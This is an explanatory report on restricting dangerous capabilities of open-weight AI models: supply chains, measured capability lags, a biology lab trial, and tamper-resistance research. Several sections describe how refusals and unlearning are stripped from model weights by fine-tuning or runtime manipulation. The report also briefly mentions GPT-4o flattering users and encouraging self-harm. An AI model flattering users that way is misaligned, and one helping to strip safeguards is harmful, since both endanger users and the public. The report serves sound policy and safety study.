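# Enforcing AI capability restrictions on open-weight models and general-purpose hardware

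## What would be restricted, and who would have to obey?

AI capability restrictions are rules or technical measures that limit what an AI model can do, who may obtain it, or what hardware may compute. They target dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could seriously help an attacker, chiefly in cyber operations or with biological or chemical weapons, or that could let a model escape human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

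Restrictions are fairly simple to enforce while one company runs a model for customers on its own computers, but much harder once the developer has published the model for anyone to download. Rules on computer chips face a separate problem, since the chips that run AI models also run video games, film effects and climate simulations.

### Weights, training and use

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small calculating units, with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers are called weights, and a large model has billions or more. Training adjusts the weights a little whenever the model's output is wrong, over billions or trillions of examples. The first and most computationally demanding stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system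 from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run.

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Engineers measure both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total for a whole training run. A common rule of thumb puts it at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Producing one token at inference takes about 2 × N. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only those. For a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴, so training takes thirty billion times as much compute as the answer.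 Newer "reasoning" models need more inference because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer, but a single answer still takes far less compute than a training run.

A finished model can still be changed. Fine-tuning trains it further on a small amount of new data, such as radiology images for a model that will assist doctors. It can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly surpass the best existing model, because it needs a teacher, but it can spread a closed model's abilities without anyone copying its weights.

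A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. Both closed and open models vary in how open they are, from models that never leave the company to releases with all data and code and no conditions on use. For enforcement, the download matters most. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos,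 a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. A company controls your dealings with the helper if the model is closed, but you take the helper home if it is open-weight.

### From the chip factory to the user

The supply chain for a large open-weight model begins with chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD and the factories that make their chips. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this concentration as one reason to regulate AI through its hardware. A designer knows who its direct buyers are and how many chips each one bought, and it can refuse orders or change its next design. But once an ordinary chip ships, the designer has no reliable way to learn what it computes or, after a resale,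 where it is.

The chips go into data centres owned either by the developer or by a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave, which rents machines to others. A cloud provider knows which account is paying, how many chips it uses and for how long, and can cut the account off. It does not normally read the customer's programs or data, but a big job is hard to hide because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. If the developer owns the data centre, no outside company can notice even the size of the job.

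Until release, the developer has more control over a model than anyone else. It chooses the training data, tests the model and decides whether to publish it. If it keeps the model closed, it can still see customers' requests and can add or change content filters at will. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. After an open release, the developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. It does not know who is running them and cannot trace abuse to its source.

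The next party is the host, a term that covers two different services. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) distinguishes them with examples: GitHub stores and shares model files, Civitai lets visitors run models on the site, and Hugging Face does both. A host that only stores files knows who uploaded a model and roughly how often people download it. It can delete the model's page, but it can't see what people do with the model after downloading it. A host that runs the model for its visitors can monitor use much as an app maker can. The number of models is a problem for both kinds of host. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025.

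Many models then pass through another company before they reach a user. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes two examples. Composer 2, the model in the programming tool Cursor, is based on a version of Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, from Alibaba. A company that modifies a model, such as Cursor's maker, knows who its customers are and can refuse them service, while Moonshot may know nothing about them. Officials were considering a disclosure rule in November 2026, which suggests that such use is hard to track from outside.

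The last party in the chain is the person who runs the model. On a private machine, only that person can see what the model is doing. The number of people who can run a model this way depends on its size. Srikumar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many open models run on relatively inexpensive hardware. But a model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight, and a consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Such a group has to own or rent data-centre hardware, and if it rents, the cloud provider can close its account.

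Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times across several jurisdictions, which makes it difficult to determine who is accountable for a harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

### Three kinds of restriction

Some restrictions limit what a model can do, and the developer has to apply them before release. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the limit is in the weights, every copy has it unless someone trains it away.

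Other restrictions limit who may obtain a model. Alibaba launched the latest edition of Qwen without releasing its weights. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Those were company decisions, but governments are moving in the same direction. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Such rules bind developers and can also bind hosts and cloud providers, but they depend on somebody controlling the copies of the model.

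The remaining restrictions concern hardware. A government can require a licence before advanced chips go to certain countries, which limits the computing that people there can do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were pressing for stricter chip controls in the year-end US defence bill. Bills such as the Chip Security Act deal with where a chip is after its sale. More ambitious proposals would build a function into the chip that reports on its use or blocks some uses. A large part of the appeal of hardware rules is that they can work without anyone knowing which model is running. For the same reason, they could also affect people who have never run an AI model.

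### Two difficulties

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to have more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If a similar fault turned up in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone adopt it or give up the old one.

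Deleting the files from the main hosts still puts off many casual users, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says it can slow a model's spread. But it does little against a determined attacker, who needs only one surviving copy.

The other difficulty is that a chip's operations reveal little about their purpose. To run a model, a processor multiplies large grids of numbers and adds up the results, layer after layer. A graphics card does much the same arithmetic to place the objects in a game, and a research computer does it to simulate the weather. The numbers aren't labelled by purpose. Patterns in the workload may suggest that a chip is running a neural network, but they give little hint of what the network is for. If someone fine-tunes a model until it no longer refuses to help with weapons, the altered model has the same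 layers and the same number of weights as the original, so the processor carries out the same sequence of operations on slightly different values. An unaltered model also uses the same operations whether it is answering a chemistry student or a poisoner.

An outsider can measure how many chips someone has. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and withhold, while data, algorithms and trained models are far harder to keep from people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rests much of its case on this difference. The number of chips someone has is a reasonable guide to whether they are training a very large model, but a poor guide to whether they are misusing a small one.

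### Five questions for any mechanism

A proposal to restrict AI can look strong on paper and bind nobody who matters. Five questions help to tell:

1. Who is bound? A rule may name the chip designer, the cloud provider, the developer, the host, the downstream modifier or the user.
2. What does that party control? A duty to prevent misuse means little for a company that can neither see the use nor stop it.
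3. How would anyone detect a breach? Some breaches show up in sales records or power consumption, and others take place on a laptop in a locked room.
4. Does the law reach the offender? A developer abroad, or an anonymous person who uploads an altered model, may be easy to identify as a rule-breaker and impossible to fine.
5. What does the rule cost people who did nothing wrong? The cost can be money, delay, lost privacy or the loss of a useful tool.

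A restriction can clearly bind a company and still be hard to apply only to the people it targets. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American law plainly reached Anthropic, the only company bound by the order, and Anthropic had full control of the models, which it ran as a service. But *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, which also cut off every American customer.

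The order was very effective at cutting off access, and everyone who had been using the models lost it. If the weights had been open, Anthropic could have closed its own service and asked hosts to delete the files, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working, for foreigners and Americans alike.

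## How much danger would a restriction on open-weight models prevent?

Restricting an open-weight model can prevent only the harm that releasing it would add. This marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Some harm is expected either way, because attackers already have the internet, closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail, and the open-weight models still in circulation. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with those resources, and 12 would succeed if they also had the new model. The marginal risk is then the damage done by two attackers. It can be negative if the model helps defenders stop more attacks than it makes possible.

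The danger that a restriction would prevent changes over time. A new open-weight model that only matches last month's best one adds very little. The first open model with some dangerous ability adds much more, especially if the closed models with that ability are available only to selected customers, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview is. If a dozen releases each add a little risk, a regulator who compares each one only with the one before it would never see the total. Comparing every release with what people could do using the internet alone avoids this problem, but it attributes to the new model harm that older models already make possible.

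### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as the open one and counting the months between their release dates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for cyber skills in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two open-weight models from Chinese developers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' practice. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind.

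AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older, and this result sets the upper end of AISI's "4 to 7 months" range. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. The range therefore describes the best current open model, and other open models may be further behind.

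In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI had tested only cyber capabilities, and it warned against drawing strong conclusions about other areas. It also said the figures can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

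The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reached a similar result for cyber with its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber capability. In overall ability, it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall.

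The research group Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025. It also reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

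| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

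It's hard to see a steady trend in these estimates, partly because they use different tests. Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data were rough, and some of the difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly. But CAISI saw something similar when it gave GLM-5.2 a private software test. The model scored well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding.

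Even at twice the usual estimate, the lag would be only about a year. A rule that stops one open release keeps the ability from unsupervised users until another developer publishes a similar model. The strongest open models of summer 2026 were all Chinese, so a US rule that bound only US developers would not have applied to them. China's draft export ban could have more effect.

The delay can still be valuable, depending on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

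### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. It had almost caught up with the top models in general rankings. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that one index placed it third among all models and another second.

Kimi K3's cyber results were much weaker. The British and American institutes tested it together before the weights came out, and CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web-page code, and scores how far it gets towards taking over the machine. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never gained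 it. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. The test also didn't penalize actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

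These scores don't reflect the effect of safeguards on the US models, which matters for marginal risk. The institutes switched off those models' outer safeguards to see the most the models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker may get more from a weaker model that helps every time than from a stronger one behind a filter, and the scores can't show how often that is true.

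The Decoder suggests that K3 may have done much better in general rankings than in cyber tests because its training data contained few examples of advanced hacking. US officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 by distillation on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block requests for such work. If this explanation is right, the filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. It is conjecture, though, and Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert both doubt that distillation explains much.

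Evidence from after the release is thinner. Anzen Research, a little-known group, audited K3's behaviour and found that its misalignment scores differed several-fold between two configurations. Some of the refusals in the audit came from the hosting company's filters, not from K3 itself. Both findings make it hard to assign a single level of risk to an open model, because its users choose the configuration and the host.

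### The trial with novices in a biology laboratory

One experiment in biology measured added risk more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned one group to use the internet without AI, and the other to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

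The researchers mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

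Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

This trial comes close to measuring marginal risk. The control group had internet access, so the difference between the groups is what the models added. The models also ran without their safety filters, so the trial approximates what someone could get from an open-weight model of equal ability after removing its safeguards.

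But the trial can't show that AI makes little difference, because so few people finished the central tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they tested only novices. Someone with a biology degree might gain more from AI, because they would know which questions to ask and could spot a wrong answer.

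The trial's biggest limitation is its date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the newest models in the trial, and participants had it only for the last two weeks. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's general index, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap and the index doesn't measure biology, but the scores suggest that by spring 2026 anyone could download a model about as capable as those the novices had used. The trial is therefore much better evidence about help that no restriction can now prevent than about help from the next model.

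Some of the novices' obstacles may also be temporary. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such errors. Other obstacles seem harder to overcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

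Results from written tests are more alarming. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models score up to 60% higher than experts with doctorates on open-ended biology and chemistry questions. The trial is a reason not to treat such scores as a measure of what a novice could do in a lab. The same caution applies to CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models do. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

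### Hugging Face and the case for defenders

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model host (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the record of more than 17,000 actions with leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account from DeepLearning.AI, identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

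Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the model helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, and that none of the stolen passwords in the logs had to leave its systems. The company advises others to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack.

If a restriction had kept GLM-5.2 off the internet, Hugging Face would have lost that time, and the loss belongs in the calculation of marginal risk. But this is one case, reported by a company whose business is hosting open models. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Closed providers could remove the first problem by letting through investigators whose identity they had checked, but the passwords would still have to go to an outside company. Not every victim can do what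 Hugging Face did. GLM-5.2 needs data-centre chips, so a small hospital under attack would have to rent them and find someone who knows how to use them.

The attack in this case came from closed models running inside a company that had turned off their safeguards for the test, so the incident is poor evidence that open models are dangerous. Uren still sees it as a preview, and expects that open models will soon be able to carry out a similar attack.

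### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Both sides of a public dispute could cite the incident in their arguments. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The first version, on NVIDIA's site, had 25 signatories. By 3 August the letter had more than 270, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign, and it published a reply three days after the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

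The letter admits that nobody can take back released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. If many teams can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

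Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wanted to settle the question for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, through mandatory safety tests.

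The letter says that open models strengthen defence. This can be true even if they strengthen attack more, so the letter doesn't quite make the claim that Amodei rejects. Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computers or build products on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Cyber

The letter has evidence behind it in cybersecurity, since attack and defence use much the same skills. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the programmer, whose fix can protect every user of the program. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes this argument in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, answers that a ransomware gang can change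 its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so defenders can gain a great deal without open weights if the model's developer works with them.

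In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Anyone can read such a fix and work out what it repairs. Epoch AI reports that the model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, each of which cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

Mozilla can respond by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it, but an organisation that installs updates once a year can't respond so easily. Open models therefore seem to help skilled defenders who can act quickly and endanger slow ones.

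Open-weight models also make attacks cheaper. A full run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the less capable V4-Pro. A restriction on the most cyber-capable open models would give slow organisations some extra months, but the delay would do them little good if they carried on as before.

The developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

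### Biology

The letter's comparison with open-source software is much weaker in biology, because a defence against a virus can't be distributed overnight like a software patch. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. Wider access to a model would do little to shorten the clinical trials and manufacturing involved in that work. The scientists who do it are also a fairly small group that developers of closed models could identify and approve for access, so they depend less on open weights than the world's network administrators do.

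Anthropic's argument is weakest in its account of the attack, which assumes a model that makes the laboratory work quick. The novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed with the models they had. But the harm from a single success could be so great that even a small rise in its probability would matter. If AI makes each difficult step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the steps are independent, success at three steps in a row becomes 2.7 times as likely (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The trial's estimate for its three central tasks together was lower, at about 1.3 times, and very uncertain.

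The case for restricting open-weight models is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity if a model can help a beginner complete the laboratory work, and weak if it can't. A developer would have to find out whether it can before publishing the weights, and a written test of biological knowledge is unlikely to be enough.

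## Can a developer build in limits that survive publication?

The content filters around a closed model are separate programs, and anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without such filters. A limit meant to survive publication therefore has to be in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can still train them further, so the limit's strength depends on how much training it takes to remove it. Researchers call this tamper resistance and often measure it in training steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights slightly.

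### Refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, after it has processed a large part of the public internet, including a good deal of virology and computer security. Refusal training rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. The model can earn that reward by learning to recognise such requests, without losing anything it knows about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

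Because the change is shallow, a little more training can reverse it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps can be enough. OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and could do this without lowering its scores on general science questions. On one test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%.

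Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals after its weights were published. Someone who wants an unrestricted model can therefore download one instead of training it. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken or remove refusals by accident. Refusals are still useful in a product that people use as supplied, but they hardly hinder anyone who wants to get round them.

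### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer prepares one collection of texts for the model to forget and another for it to keep. A method called circuit breaking changes the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Texts in the first collection then produce very different activations than before, while activations for the second stay much the same. Another method trains the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely when the text concerns a forbidden subject. With either method, a model that could answer expert questions on that subject should end up guessing.

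But unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights and only disrupts the model's access to it. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had undergone circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to the forbidden biology. The defence quickly stopped working. Other models, which had been trained on very little of that biology, still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning. So the circuit-broken models can't have learned the biology from the Wikipedia text, and must have retained it through unlearning.

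*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the method that makes every word equally likely. About half a million tokens of further training undid most of its effect.

New defences tend to look better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Casper and colleagues note in their survey that inventors often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

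### Rehearsing the attack

One way to make unlearning last is to practise against an attacker during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. They began with a model that had already undergone unlearning. In each round, the software fine-tuned a copy of the model as an attacker would and measured how much forbidden knowledge came back. It then adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would recover less. In simplified form, the training looked for weights that minimise

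λ₁ × (average loss after an attack) + λ₂ × (loss on ordinary tasks).

The first loss is low if the attacked copy still lacks the restricted knowledge, and the second is low if the original model remains useful. The two λs set the balance between them, which is necessary because a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by filling the weights with random numbers, which would also make the model useless.

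When the first loss rewarded the attacked copy for being as wrong as possible, the model learned to obstruct the attacker for only the first few steps, but rewarding uncertainty made the obstruction last for the whole practice attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tried up to 26 attacks, some of which had not appeared in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps. They assumed that the attacker had limited computing power. Someone with enough computing power to repeat a large fraction of the original training could build an unrestricted model from scratch anyway.

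TAR's inventors were claiming resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps by the time Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google examined it. Qi's team repeated some of the original attacks on TAR and on a similar defence called RepNoise. They kept very close to the inventors' set-up but ran each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Some of the repeats broke the defences. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Under two attack settings, the most harmful of the five new runs scored almost the same as the model without the defence. Small changes to the attack settings or to the wording of the test also made the defences look much weaker.

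An attacker needs only one of the five runs to work, since they can keep the model from that run and delete the rest. The average result can therefore look reassuring even when the defence has failed in practice.

More recent work has not solved the problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks still defeat defences of this type. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal. People who run a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or activations while it runs, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged.

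### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous texts before training starts, so that later training has no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology, using a filter that could work in two stages. A word search first let through every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small language model then identified which of the rest dealt with the dangerous subjects. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped everything the word search had caught. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection, many of them harmless. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

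The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They tested them with fairly harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. Tests like this are easy to game. On the standard version, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

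The team then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas defences added after training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, now rates data filtering among the most important ways to reduce the risk of releasing an open-weight model.

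Still, 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars.

The text for the attack could be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to produce. They expect a collection of truly dangerous material to require more expertise, and they think this could become the attacker's main obstacle, rather than computing power. Nobody yet knows how good the collection would have to be.

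Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question with its paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but every defence the researchers tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

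How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little if a search engine can turn up the dangerous facts, because a person could use the search engine directly. But human experts search more effectively than beginners, and a model that knows the field may have the same advantage over one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. If the advantage is real, a filtered model with a web browser would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one.

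Teaching the filtered models false biology as well did not limit them further. The false documents often raised the models' scores, possibly because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess the answers.

### Facts and skills

Filtering seems to work for removing precise scientific facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents, but it works much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests. In some experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no particular knowledge to be rude, but can't work out the details of a laboratory method from its general knowledge of language.

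Partial filtering may achieve nothing, even for factual knowledge. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and used about half as much text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After OpenAI had removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected. A model that reads half of the virology papers may still learn most of the virology, so this result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. But a developer can truthfully say it filtered the data even when the filter made no measurable difference, and outsiders can't tell whether it did because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

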